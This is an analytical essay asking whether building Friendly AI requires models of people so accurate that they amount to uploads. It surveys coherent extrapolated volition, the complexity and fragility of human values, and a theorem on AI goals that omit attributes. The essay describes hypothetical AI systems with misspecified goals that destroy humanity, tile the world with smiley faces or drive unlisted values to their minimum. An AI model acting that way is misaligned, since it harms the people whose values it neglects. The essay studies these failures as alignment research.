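# Does Friendly AI Require a Model of Human Values, and Is It Therefore as Hard as Uploading?

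## Friendly AI, uploading and the argument that links them

Friendly AI is the project of building an artificial intelligence, possibly one far more capable than any person, whose goals reliably lead it to do what is good for people. Uploading is copying a particular person's mind into a computer and running the copy there. The two seem to have little in common, because Friendly AI belongs to computer science and moral philosophy, while uploading belongs to neuroscience and the engineering of brain scanners.

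The argument linking Friendly AI to uploading starts from the premise that an AI can serve what people value only if it can tell what that is. Human values (whatever it is about people that determines which outcomes are good by their own standards, including what they would endorse on reflection) seem too intricate for anyone to write down. The builders therefore need accurate models of actual people, and a model that was accurate enough would amount to an upload, a copy of a person's mind. If that is right, Friendly AI requires uploading and is at least as hard to achieve.

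### Friendly AI in 2001

The term "Friendly AI" goes back to the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and to its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used it for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems that have advanced at least to the point of making real-world plans in pursuit of goals. A design therefore may not depend on the AI remaining unintelligent or believing something false, because it would fail once the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody can hold a capable AI in check by force. The definition concerns only outward behaviour, so a Friendly AI need not contain a copy of the human instinct for friendship.

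Programmers may not know the facts that determine which behaviour is friendly. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A friendly traffic controller would direct cars to whichever side actually has fewer crashes. Nobody could list every such case in advance, and Yudkowsky required that a real Friendly AI not need instructions for every situation.

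The same document contains an early version of the later argument. Sceptics often answer a short definition of friendliness with a story in which an AI, told to settle the Riemann Hypothesis (a famous conjecture in mathematics), turns the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. Yudkowsky observed that the story works because every listener immediately knows this is unfriendly. People use a great deal of mental complexity to make that judgement, and an AI that fully understood this complexity might need no compromises in its design. At this stage he was asking for an AI that understands human judgement, which may or may not be the same as having a copy of a person who exercises it.

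### Coherent extrapolated volition

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided the work into three jobs: keeping a well-specified goal intact while the AI rewrites its own code, choosing something good for the AI to do, and designing a framework for goals that does not wipe out the human species by default. He called the third job the hard part and illustrated it with an AI trained to make humans smile, which ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He put the second about midway in difficulty. The argument about uploading bears mainly on this second job, so having uploads would leave the other two undone, unless an upload took the place of the AI.

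Yudkowsky's proposal for the goal starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to pick one of two boxes. Fred chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a plain sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his *volition*. Giving Fred box A because he asked for it would not help him. Correcting his choice takes only one fact. It is much harder to say what Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. He would have to learn whole disciplines, answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter. *Extrapolation* means working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

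The AI extrapolates by a procedure that Yudkowsky calls the dynamic and admits he cannot yet describe. He does describe its input, which is knowledge about the person, perhaps in the form of "a complete readout of your brain-state", or perhaps only a rough model of the state of the person's mind. Most of the dispute about uploading is over which of these the dynamic needs. A complete readout of a brain, set running, is an upload, but an approximate model could take many forms, some of them far easier to produce.

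Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the procedure to the whole of humanity. The AI is to act on what people would want if they had more knowledge, could think faster, had spent longer growing up together and were closer to being "the people we wished we were". It acts only where these extrapolated wishes agree, and agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require less agreement to rule out a narrow slice of the future than to steer everybody into one.

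One of Yudkowsky's examples suggests that this takes a very good model of a person. Fred decides to murder Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. Fred's mind-state shows that he hates Steve and that the explanation is a rationalisation. It also shows that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that if he felt less hatred he would look back on the plan with horror. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. No record of what Fred says or does would obviously support that verdict, and in the example the AI looks inside Fred's head and at the history of what it finds there.

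Other parts of the proposal require less accuracy. Yudkowsky introduces *spread* for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes are random or too hard to predict, *muddle* for cases where they contradict each other, and *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. The AI is supposed to measure these quantities and allow for them. He concedes that social interaction is probably intractable to predict, and that individual volition is no less so. When the uncertainty grows too large, a young Friendly AI is supposed to leave the question open and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down. Such a procedure could run on imperfect models, but it would act less often.

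### What an upload is

An upload is a running computer copy of a particular person's mind. Making one by copying the brain is usually called whole brain emulation, which EA Forum's *Whole brain emulation* defines as "the fine-grain modeling of the computational structure of the human brain". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. A *model of a person* is a much broader term for anything that predicts what a particular person would choose or judge, from a profile built from a questionnaire to a simulation of all the person's neurons. Every upload is therefore a model of a person, but the argument needs something close to the converse, that every model of a person beyond a certain accuracy is an upload.

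Even for brain simulations, it is not obvious what counts as accurate. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, asks how one would explain to an AI built for limited tasks that it should scan a human brain and simulate it well enough that the result is not psychotic. He calls a simulation adequate if using it in place of the real process, for whatever people would have used that process for, gives an expected value within some small margin ε of what the real process would have given. He points out that "adequate" is value-laden. A copy that preserved a woman's arithmetic but dulled her affections might be adequate for bookkeeping but useless for finding out what she cares about. Anyone who wants to learn human values from uploads therefore has to know which features of a mind the copying must not damage, and that is already part of the friendliness problem.

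### "Hard" and "complete"

The vocabulary of the argument comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much work they take. A problem A *reduces* to a problem B if a solution to B yields a solution to A at little extra cost. Multiplication, for example, reduces to squaring. Suppose a machine can square numbers, add, subtract and halve, but cannot multiply. It can still find 7 × 5. It squares 12 (the sum of 7 and 5) to get 144, takes away 49 and 25, which are the squares of 7 and 5, and halves the remaining 70 to get 35. In general

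ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²) / 2.

Squaring also reduces to multiplication, because a² is a × a. Since each task reduces to the other, neither can be much harder than the other. If A reduces to B but we don't have a reduction from B to A, we can conclude only that B is at least as hard as A.

Complexity theorists call a problem *hard* for a class of problems if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* for the class if it also belongs to the class itself. For the present purpose the class is everything that a solution to uploading would solve. That gives two definitions:

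- Friendliness is **uploading-hard** if solving it would give us uploading. Uploading reduces to friendliness.
- Friendliness is **uploading-complete** if it is uploading-hard and uploading would also solve friendliness. Each reduces to the other.

If Friendly AI requires uploading, then uploading reduces to Friendly AI, because anyone who has built a Friendly AI must have solved uploading along the way. This direction is easy to reverse by mistake. The reduction makes Friendly AI uploading-hard. Calling it uploading-complete adds the large claim that uploading is enough to produce Friendly AI, and people often say "complete" when they have argued only for "hard". If Friendly AI is only uploading-hard, somebody could perfect brain emulation and still have most of the work ahead.

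A reduction in complexity theory works with any solution to B, however that solution works internally. Likewise, friendliness is uploading-hard only if every workable route to Friendly AI produces uploads, so a single route that works without them would refute the claim. The claim could also mean only that a friendly superintelligence could invent uploading if people asked it to. That is presumably true but uninteresting, because the same holds for many other technologies. The argument is for a stronger claim, that accurate copies of people must exist before the AI has its goal or be made as part of giving it one.

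### The argument in numbered premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. The AI's goal must be fixed by what people value.
2. What people value is too complex, and too easily spoiled by small errors, for anyone to write it down.
3. So the builders need accurate models of people.
4. They need models of many real people.
5. Models that accurate are in effect uploads.

The conclusion is that friendliness is uploading-hard. To get from there to uploading-complete takes one more premise:

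6. Uploads would suffice for making an AI friendly.

Premise 1, that what people value must determine the AI's goal, is nearly part of the definition of Friendly AI, at least for an AI that acts on its own judgement and on a large scale. The premise is less secure for an AI confined to narrow tasks, or for one with *corrigibility*, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown from its operators. Either might need only a goal that depends much less on what people value.

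The smiley faces and the Riemann Hypothesis story illustrate the claim in premise 2 that a written goal will go wrong, but because they are invented, they cannot show how complex human values are. Yudkowsky called writing an ordinary program to extrapolate volition "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". In every case, he had in mind a generally intelligent AI that learns to do it.

That remark casts doubt on premise 3. If the AI learns to work out what people want, the models of people may sit inside the AI, and the builders may never have to construct one. Giving an AI a procedure for finding out what people value, instead of a description of what they value, is called *indirect specification*, and CEV is an example. A participant in *Is designing "consider the designer's ideals" in an AI difficult?*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, proposed having the AI design the brain scanner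 and run the behavioural experiments that calibrate its models of the brain, while the researchers spot-check its science. This plan would still produce accurate models of people, but a capable AI would produce them, so the builders would not need them first. The step from "nobody can write the values down" to "the builders need the models" therefore requires a reason why the builders cannot delegate the modelling, and the usual statement of the argument does not give one.

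Premise 4 calls for models of many people because CEV is meant to represent humanity. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include people's influence on one another as they grow up together, and not the person each would become "alone in a padded cell". The conclusion does not depend on this premise, because a single person modelled to the standard of premise 5 would already be an upload, and one upload is enough to make friendliness uploading-hard. Requiring many people does make the task larger, since a technique that works once on a willing volunteer would need further development before it could cover a population. It also prevents the builders from picking one person they trust and using her values for everyone.

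The argument depends mostly on premise 5 and on the word "accurate", which also appears in premise 3. The builders need models accurate enough to determine a good goal, while a model that amounts to an upload is accurate enough to stand in for a person in every respect. The first four premises don't show that these standards are the same. An AI that has to know whether a man would endorse his hatred on reflection may not need to know how he ties his shoes. If friendliness requires less accuracy than an upload does, the argument proves only that Friendly AI needs good models of people, which few would deny. Its defender has to show that values are spread through so much of a mind that nobody can model them without modelling the rest.

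The obvious worry about premise 6 is that a perfect copy of a person is only as good as the person. *3. Uploading*, the third part of a series on AI, alignment and ethics, argues more generally that uploads are not aligned with humans, or even with each other, because humans are not aligned with other humans. A defender can reply that uploads might provide information about values without holding any power. But somebody would still have to build the AI that uses this information and keep its goal stable while it improves itself.

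### The argument on LessWrong

In an early comparison of the two projects, a 2010 contributor to LessWrong, where many people interested in Yudkowsky's work gathered, proposed pursuing whole brain emulation first as a hedge against failing to solve friendliness in time. He argued that emulation is simpler because Friendly AI research has to reverse-engineer both consciousness and human notions of morality, while emulation can skip morality. Many reasonably stable and sane minds already exist, he reasoned, so engineers need only copy them and speed them up.

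He then supposed that he was wrong about that and that the two tasks were equally difficult. In one world, scientists build an AI they believe is friendly, examine it as well as they can and connect it to the internet. In another, they upload a thousand of their best engineers, psychologists, philosophers and business people. If a few of the uploads turned out to be sociopaths, the others could stop them, whereas a mistake about the single AI might be irreversible.

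If Friendly AI were uploading-hard, one would expect emulation to be the simpler task, because a problem is at least as difficult as any problem that reduces to it. However, the proposal does not show that uploading reduces to Friendly AI. It ranks the two projects by what each would involve, and one problem can be harder than another without containing it. The proposal mainly supports premise 6, because it treats uploads as a way to get most of what people want from Friendly AI.

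Commenters disputed this point. Several expected engineered AI to arrive long before emulation, possibly helped by the same neuroscience. Others pointed out that uploads would still have to solve friendliness before anyone could safely make them much smarter, because nobody knows how to increase a mind's intelligence while holding its values constant. On this view, uploading would provide faster or more numerous researchers but leave the problem itself unchanged. In a reply closer to the argument for hardness, a commenter argued that both projects require someone to do the neuroscience, and that in Yudkowsky's plan the AI does it.

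Later that year, multifoliaterose (2010) expressed a similar preference for a different reason in *Friendly AI Research and Taskification*. He wrote that nobody had broken Friendly AI down into tasks small enough for systematic progress. He could not see how to begin getting an AI to recognise humans as distinguished beings, let alone be friendly to them. He thought it more promising to emulate a trusted and highly intelligent person who cares about human well-being. One commenter proposed using cognitive neuroscience to find out human values and how people think about ethics, automating that thinking and applying it to the values, and giving the result to an AI as its goal. This plan relies on premise 3 almost unchanged, with human scientists doing the modelling. However, it requires an account of how people in general decide, which is well short of a copy of any particular person. Another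 commenter wanted to start with decision theory, the formal study of choice, to learn what data define a decision problem, and only then extract those data from human beings. Both plans involve studying people closely, but neither obviously ends in an upload, which counts against premise 5.

### Upload necessity and upload sufficiency

The closest thing to a full defence of both halves of the argument is a 2025 forum post, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. (*Alignment* is the current word for getting an AI's goals to match those of the people it serves.) The post starts with an existence proof. A copy of a person's scanned brain, run faster than the original, would be a more capable agent that shares the original's goals, or nearly does. The post then hypothesizes that this is essentially the only example of such an agent.

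It defines two claims that correspond closely to "hard" and "complete". *Upload necessity* is the claim that a smarter agent aligned with a given person must be built around an emulation of her. In the weak version, any other construction is very difficult in practice; in the strong version, no other construction can achieve perfect alignment. *Upload sufficiency* is the claim that an emulation would be aligned with its original. In the weak version, it would care about her at least a little; in the strong version, near-perfect alignment is achievable. Necessity corresponds to uploading-hard, and necessity with sufficiency to uploading-complete. The author finds it plausible that strong necessity holds for nearly everyone but is sure that strong sufficiency does not, since no law of nature makes a copy cooperate with its original. The author, though a committed defender of the link, is therefore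 more confident of "hard" than of "complete".

The support for necessity comes largely from an example. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI tries to advance a person's goal without knowing what the goal is, and treats her behaviour as evidence about it. Suppose the method works and the AI makes its decisions by consulting an ever better model of her. It would not need to know how she bends her wrist when flossing. But it would face an enormous variety of tasks, and the post's author predicts that a model able to answer questions about her preferences across all of them will end up as a full emulation. In the discussion under the post, the author explains that human values may be about as complex as the mind that holds them, so that evaluating them exactly means running the mind. Premise 5 needs this claim, but it is a conjecture. The author knows of no airtight mathematical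 argument either way, and wishes for a theorem showing that an aligned agent must contain a model of the person it serves. Even such a theorem would leave open how detailed the model has to be.

The post also discusses everyday cases that seem to refute necessity. Parents look after their children's interests, and friends look after each other's, without running emulations of them. The author replies that parents partly shape their children's values to suit themselves, and that close friendship consists largely in simulating one's friend in detail. This is a fair account of why modelling helps, but it does little to show that the model must be complete, because one friend's simulation of another is far from complete. The author does accept the fully selfless altruist as a potential counterexample, since such altruists might be roughly aligned with one another without being copies.

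The post differs from the argument about Friendly AI in two further ways. It rejects the idea of "human values" and deals only with aligning one AI to one person, so it doesn't support premise 4. It also rests on a philosophical assumption, as a commenter pointed out. If there are facts about the right way to turn a person's drives and half-formed intuitions into definite preferences, an AI could apply those facts without running the person at all. An emulation might even do worse, since the person copied might never manage the philosophy required. The author replied that he thinks there are no such facts, and that most people can settle what they want only by going through the thinking themselves. He conceded that a pointer to a person is probably much simpler than a model of her. He said his objection to pointers is practical, because he can see how to build the model, by training a system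 to imitate her, but not how to build the pointer.

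## How complex human values are, and how exactly they must be described

Premise 2, that what people value is too complex and too easily spoiled for anyone to write down, combines the claim that a description of human values would have to be long with the claim that a small mistake would ruin it. The premise holds only if both are true. A telephone directory is long, but a misprint in it makes one subscriber miss a few calls. If human values were like that, builders could write a long and imperfect description and lose little by its mistakes. The combination of a safe is useless if one digit is wrong, but it is short. Somebody might work out an equally short description of human values and write it down in an afternoon, even if every detail had to be right.

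### The argument that values are complex

The usual measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A sequence of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky applies this measure to an AI that its builders must finish before they switch it on, and that therefore can't learn anything more by observing people. He says its goal would have to contain a large amount of data for the AI to behave even acceptably.

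Yudkowsky's best-known illustration comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. A device called the Outcome Pump resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, cannot reach his elderly mother in a burning building. The pump does not take instructions in English, so he gives it her photograph and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. He could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. Each fix adds another of his judgements, and there is no obvious end to them. He wants her alive, but also unburnt, not traumatised and still in touch with the people she knows. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though he would rather avoid it, and he would be less sure about the life of a convicted murderer. Yudkowsky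 concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

Some commenters blamed the disaster on how the owner sets up his wish. He rewards every extra metre, so the pump selects freak events that throw her as far as possible. He could have asked only that she be more than 100 metres away in twenty minutes, with a less extreme chance of a reset. Most futures that passed this test would be ordinary rescues, unless a rescue was very improbable to begin with. The objection suggests that the harm from an incomplete wish depends on how hard the device optimises, although it doesn't make the owner's values any simpler.

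In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the story to correct some readers who thought it claimed that a superintelligent machine couldn't understand or predict human values. The story is about how much information somebody has to put into the AI's goal, however well the AI understands people.

*Complexity of value* gives the argument in a more abstract form. Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things many cultures value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Some of these look like means to others. Freedom tends to make people happier, so a weak AI whose only goal is happiness might promote it. A powerful one would have no further use for freedom, because it would have more efficient methods, such as filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness. Yudkowsky infers that people value freedom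 separately from happiness.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) ask what a very powerful machine would do if it followed a moral theory exactly. A machine that maximised pleasure might cover its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating one moment of bliss. One that minimised human suffering would find a painless way to kill everybody. One that maximised the satisfaction of desires might rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground.

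Such cases count against the short formulas proposed so far, but there might be one that nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky doubts it because most strings can't be compressed. Suppose that a full description of human values takes 1,000 bytes. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length and only 256⁹⁹⁰ strings of 990 bytes, so at most about one string in 2⁸⁰ can be shortened to 990 bytes. (Yudkowsky gives the far more cautious figure of one in 1,024.) A string picked at random is therefore almost certainly incompressible. This argument is weaker evidence than the failed formulas, because human values weren't picked at random. Evolution and culture produced them, and the products of such processes are often full of regularities, which is why computers can compress texts and photographs.

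Yudkowsky also thinks that values, unlike factual reasoning, have no simple core. The core of factual reasoning is roughly a preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Evolution selected our ancestors for finding fruit and avoiding snakes, but the same core also applies to astronomy, so their descendants could work out the motions of the planets. If he is right about values, an AI that behaves well on three kinds of moral problem may behave badly on a fourth that is unlike them.

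Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, argued that the problem is solvable, though not simply, and that a wise strategy would rely on "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values". This recommendation is close to premise 3. An upload would be one way to inherit human values, but he does not single it out.

### Evidence from psychology

Muehlhauser and Helm, who wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also collected experimental evidence. In one experiment, men looked at photographs of two women's faces, pointed to the more attractive one and then explained their choice with the photograph in hand. Sometimes the experimenters had secretly swapped the pictures. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some said they liked her smile, although the woman they had actually picked looked solemn. Studies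 of split-brain patients, in whom the two halves of the brain cannot communicate, gave similar results. When researchers showed the command "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere, he got up and walked away. When they asked him why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge, answering with his left hemisphere, which had not received the command.

Both findings are about self-knowledge. If people often cannot tell why they choose what they choose, builders will not get a correct description of human values by asking people for one. This supports premise 2 regardless of how long the description would be, since people can be mistaken about even a very simple preference.

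Muehlhauser and Helm cite further experiments in which the smell of fresh bread, a trace of foul-smelling spray or a feeling of being clean altered people's moral judgements. Later researchers have often failed to reproduce such effects. Even if the effects are real, a person who learned that a smell had swayed her judgement would probably reject its influence. An AI that extrapolated her values should then treat that influence as noise.

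Neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, offers more direct evidence about complexity. In primates, the firing rates of certain neurons encode how valuable the animal expects each available action to be. These values come from at least two processes. A *model-free* process favours whatever brought a reward before, while a *model-based* process pursues goals using some representation of the result. Both keep adjusting with experience. The brain may also add up separate values for the many properties of a single object, and it usually measures value against a shifting reference point, which can depend on whether the person believes she already owns the object.

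Muehlhauser and Helm infer that human values, as the brain encodes them, are complex and difficult to specify. The inference is weaker than it looks, because complicated machinery can compute something simple, as a pocket calculator's intricate circuits do when they add two numbers. To show that values are complex, one would have to show that no simpler description yields the same value judgments, and studying the brain's mechanisms doesn't establish that.

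They themselves suspect that people's values would be simpler on reflection than they are now. Someone who could choose her own preferences might drop the craving for ice cream that evolution and her culture gave her. If they are right, extrapolation would remove much of the complexity of present values, and the AI's final goal might be short. However, the extrapolation has to start from the values people have now, so those would still need a long description.

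### Three estimates of length

A description of human values can be far too long to write by hand and still be much shorter than a description of a whole mind. The argument that Friendly AI is as hard as uploading therefore depends on roughly how long the description of values is.

The defender of upload necessity gives the highest estimate. He thinks a person's values may be about as complex as her mind. He allows for exceptions such as hardcore preference utilitarians, whose values rest mostly on the principle of satisfying everyone's preferences, which is much simpler than their minds. But he expects even them to care a little more about themselves and those close to them than about others, and he thinks this self-reference makes values much more complex. For example, he wants to keep solving mathematical problems himself, not just for somebody to solve them.

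The example does not show that a description of his values must be as long as a description of his mind. A goal can refer to a person without containing a description of her, just as an address identifies a house without containing the floor plan. Apart from the difficulty of building such a pointer, he objects that his values would be better satisfied if a model of him became powerful than if something alien did, but that is only a reason for him to prefer the model. *Value is complex and fragile* makes a more modest claim about values and the brain. If scientists understood how every synapse, neurotransmitter and protein worked, and had a complete map of someone's brain, an AI could in principle compute her judgement of any finite set of outcomes. A brain map would therefore be enough to specify those judgements, but something much shorter might be enough too.

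A much lower estimate follows from the work of Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, who divides the brain into two systems. The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex and cerebellum and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Its output is more or less random early in life and becomes useful through learning. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that the genes specify and sends rewards to the learning subsystem. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, describes these rules as relatively fixed and "hand-coded" by evolution early in the history of the species.

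In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes places the innate drives behind compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice in the steering subsystem. He thinks these drives are separate from general intelligence. He points out that high-functioning sociopaths can correctly answer questions about what is honourable or just, but the answers do not motivate them.

If he is right, the part of the brain that makes people care about each other may have a fairly short description, one that leaves out nearly everything a person knows. That description may still be hard to write, because the hypothalamus and brainstem, though small, contain many specialised types of cell, and neuroscientists do not yet know how the social drives work. Part of the difficulty is that an innate circuit has no direct access to learned concepts. Genes cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons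 will come to represent a friend, so it is unclear how an innate drive could respond to a friend.

Drives also differ from values. Nobody is born wanting to get out of debt. A person comes to want it because her drives act on what she has learned about money, and two people with much the same drives can grow up to be a monk and a soldier. A list of drives is more like a recipe for people who have values than a description of anyone's values. An AI with the same drives would still need an upbringing, and its builders could not be sure what values it would end up with.

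The lowest estimate of complexity comes from people who think that only a subset of human values matters. One commenter on LessWrong argued that researchers who try to capture all human values avoid having to decide what is moral, but end up with something very complex. The moral part may be easier to specify, because philosophers have long looked for simple principles behind it. It may also be safer, because the whole includes paranoia, ambition and loyalty to one's own tribe, none of which he would want in a superintelligent machine. Similarly, a commenter called Roko says in *What is human morals and metamorals?* that people are most motivated when they have someone to fear and hate, and that most of those in the discussion would rather not have this trait.

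The subset view is a good objection to copying people wholesale, since an upload would include the hatred. It is less effective against premise 2. Somebody has to choose the subset, and the simple principles philosophers have offered for doing so include the ones that go wrong in Muehlhauser and Helm's examples. Beauty and adventure are arguably not moral values, yet few people would want an AI to abolish them. The view is more convincing for an AI with one narrow job, because people can look after everything else themselves.

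### What the genome and the synapses can tell us

The sizes of the human genome and the brain give a sense of scale. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so holds 2 bits, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. The genetic instructions for every innate drive have to fit in this space, along with those for the liver and the skeleton. A brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse can have 26 distinguishable strengths, it holds about 4.7 bits, because 2^4.7 is about 26. All the synapses together then hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes, some 76,000 times as much as the genome.

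Neither number measures human values. The genome does not contain what people learn from their culture, such as the idea that slavery is wrong. It also works only when the machinery of a living cell reads it, and an AI's programmers would have to supply some equivalent. The synapses do contain what people have learned, but much of that is faces, vocabulary and how to ride a bicycle rather than values. The 59 terabytes is also a storage capacity, which a brain may use redundantly, and the brain may store information elsewhere too.

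The part of culture that reaches people through language may be fairly small. If someone hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 20 years, and each word carries about 10 bits, the total is 146 million words, or about 0.2 gigabytes. This estimate leaves out everything she learned by watching other people, and how she interpreted it all.

A short description may also be unusable. Yudkowsky concedes that a fairly small program might pick out human values by re-running evolution, creating a hundred billion intelligent species and discarding them until one resembled humanity. Running that program would take an unrealistic amount of computing power and do terrible things to the minds it created. He therefore counts only descriptions that builders could use in practice and in good conscience.

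Premise 2 can hold despite most of this uncertainty. If the innate drives took up only a thousandth of the genome, their description would still run to nearly 800,000 bytes, about the length of a long novel. That is a lot to write correctly by hand, and it doesn't include anything learned. Premise 5, that sufficiently accurate models are in effect uploads, depends much more on the size. Only the highest estimate supports it, because on that estimate a description of someone's values is about as long as a description of her mind.

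### Which mistakes ruin a goal

*Fragility of value* is Yudkowsky's name for the claim that human values must be described accurately. Suppose it takes exactly 1,000 bytes to specify worthwhile happiness. An AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, because the missing 50 might specify that somebody must be conscious and experience the happiness. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a related view that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value of the best achievable ones, and that many others fall far short even though they seem advanced and full of things people care about. Premise 2 needs a stronger claim, since a future could fall far short of the best and still be very good.

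A commenter on LessWrong doubted that value is fragile because no two people have identical values, yet few people would expect a neighbour's ideal world to be worthless. But the neighbour probably cares about most of the same things in somewhat different proportions. Leaving consciousness out of a description of human values is a different kind of mistake, because it omits one of those things entirely.

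*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses goals that omit some of what a human values. In its model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, each a separate source of value to the human. More of any attribute is better, but all of them use limited resources, so eventually the AI can increase one only by decreasing another. The human gives the AI a goal that includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.

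"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its minimum there. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. The AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal. This would increase its score, so the state could not be final. The AI would do this even without hostility towards the missing attributes, because it has a use for the resources.

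How much this matters depends on how bad the minimum is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system's goal includes only revenue and engagement, it ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The loss stops at almost a third of the value, though that may be more than the system added in the first place.

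A further theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and some missing attribute must be able to fall low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the first condition holds if each attribute contributes separately to value and to resource use, every extra unit of an attribute takes at least some fixed amount of resources, and the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

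To see the effect with two attributes, suppose an AI divides 10 units of resources, giving *a* to health and *b* to friendship. The true value is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit given to either one adds less value than the one before. The table shows how the AI divides the resources under five different goals.

| Goal given to the AI | Resources for health and friendship | True value |
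|---|---|---|
| ln *a* + ln *b* (correct) | 5 and 5 | 3.22 |
| 0.6 ln *a* + 0.4 ln *b* | 6 and 4 | 3.18 |
| 0.9 ln *a* + 0.1 ln *b* | 9 and 1 | 2.20 |
| ln *a* (friendship omitted) | towards 10 and 0 | falls without limit |
| 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* | towards 10 and 0 | falls without limit |

Getting the weights slightly wrong loses very little value. If the AI gives health a weight of 0.5 + *e* and friendship 0.5 − *e*, the loss is −ln(1 − 4*e*²), which is about 4*e*² when *e* is small. Halving a small error therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter. Even weights of 0.9 and 0.1 preserve most of the value.

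Omitting friendship is much worse, because the AI can always gain a bit more health by taking from friendship, however little is left. The true value is about −0.01 when *b* falls to 0.1 and −4.6 when *b* falls to 0.001.

The goal 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* fails as badly, although it includes both attributes. It leaves out diminishing returns, so every unit the AI moves from friendship to health raises its score by 0.2, and the AI has no reason to stop. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would have the same result. A builder can therefore list everything people care about and still fail by getting the mathematical form of the goal wrong. A goal can also omit an attribute by measuring the wrong thing, as in Yudkowsky's early example, where the goal includes smiles but not happiness itself.

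Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that an incomplete goal can be safe if the AI has to leave the missing attributes as they are. Suppose health, *a*, is 3 and friendship, *b*, is 4, with 3 units unused. An AI that maximizes only health but must leave friendship unchanged raises *a* to 6, and the true value rises from 2.48 to 3.18. It is difficult to make an AI leave alone the many things that nobody has listed.

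Their other remedy is for the human to revise the goal at regular intervals. Combined with the rule against changing attributes missing from the goal, this leads to the best possible state even if the goal mentions only two attributes at a time. The human has to choose the attribute where extra resources would do the most good at that moment and the one where they would do the least. Her choices then reflect all the complexity of her values without her having to write it down.

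### What premise 2 needs

Small errors in how much an AI cares about each thing do not make premise 2 true. The AI's goal must leave something out, or have a shape that gives the AI a reason to sacrifice one thing entirely for another. The neglected thing must compete for resources with whatever the AI is pursuing, and having as little of it as possible must be intolerable. The AI must also optimise hard enough to get near that minimum, which the owner of the Outcome Pump might have avoided with a more modest wish. A superintelligent AI with an open-ended goal could plausibly meet all these conditions, though an AI with a limited task might not.

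This also affects what "accurate" should mean in premises 3 and 5. The builders need a model that covers everything people care about and gets the general shape of those values right, including where more of one thing stops making up for the loss of another. The model can be rough about the exact proportions. An upload would capture those proportions precisely, along with a vast number of details that have no bearing on values.

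Still, a faithful copy of a person would be useful because it would include values that nobody had thought to list. Nobody knows whether a list of human values is complete, and a questionnaire covers only what someone thought to ask. But other methods might also pick up such values if they drew on a broad enough record of how people live and what they object to.

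## Whether the researchers need the model or only the AI does

According to premise 3, builders who cannot write human values down need accurate models of people instead. This could mean any of three things:

- The researchers need a finished model of human values before they build the AI.
- The researchers need a theory of what values are. They must know which facts about a person make it true that she values something, but they need not know what anyone in particular values.
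- Only the running AI needs a model of human values, and it makes that model itself.

An AI that sets out to learn human values may need to know beforehand what values are, even if researchers cannot give it a model of the ones people hold. A linguist sent to record an undescribed language is in a similar position. Her university cannot give her a dictionary of the language, but she has to know what words and grammar are to analyse her recordings.

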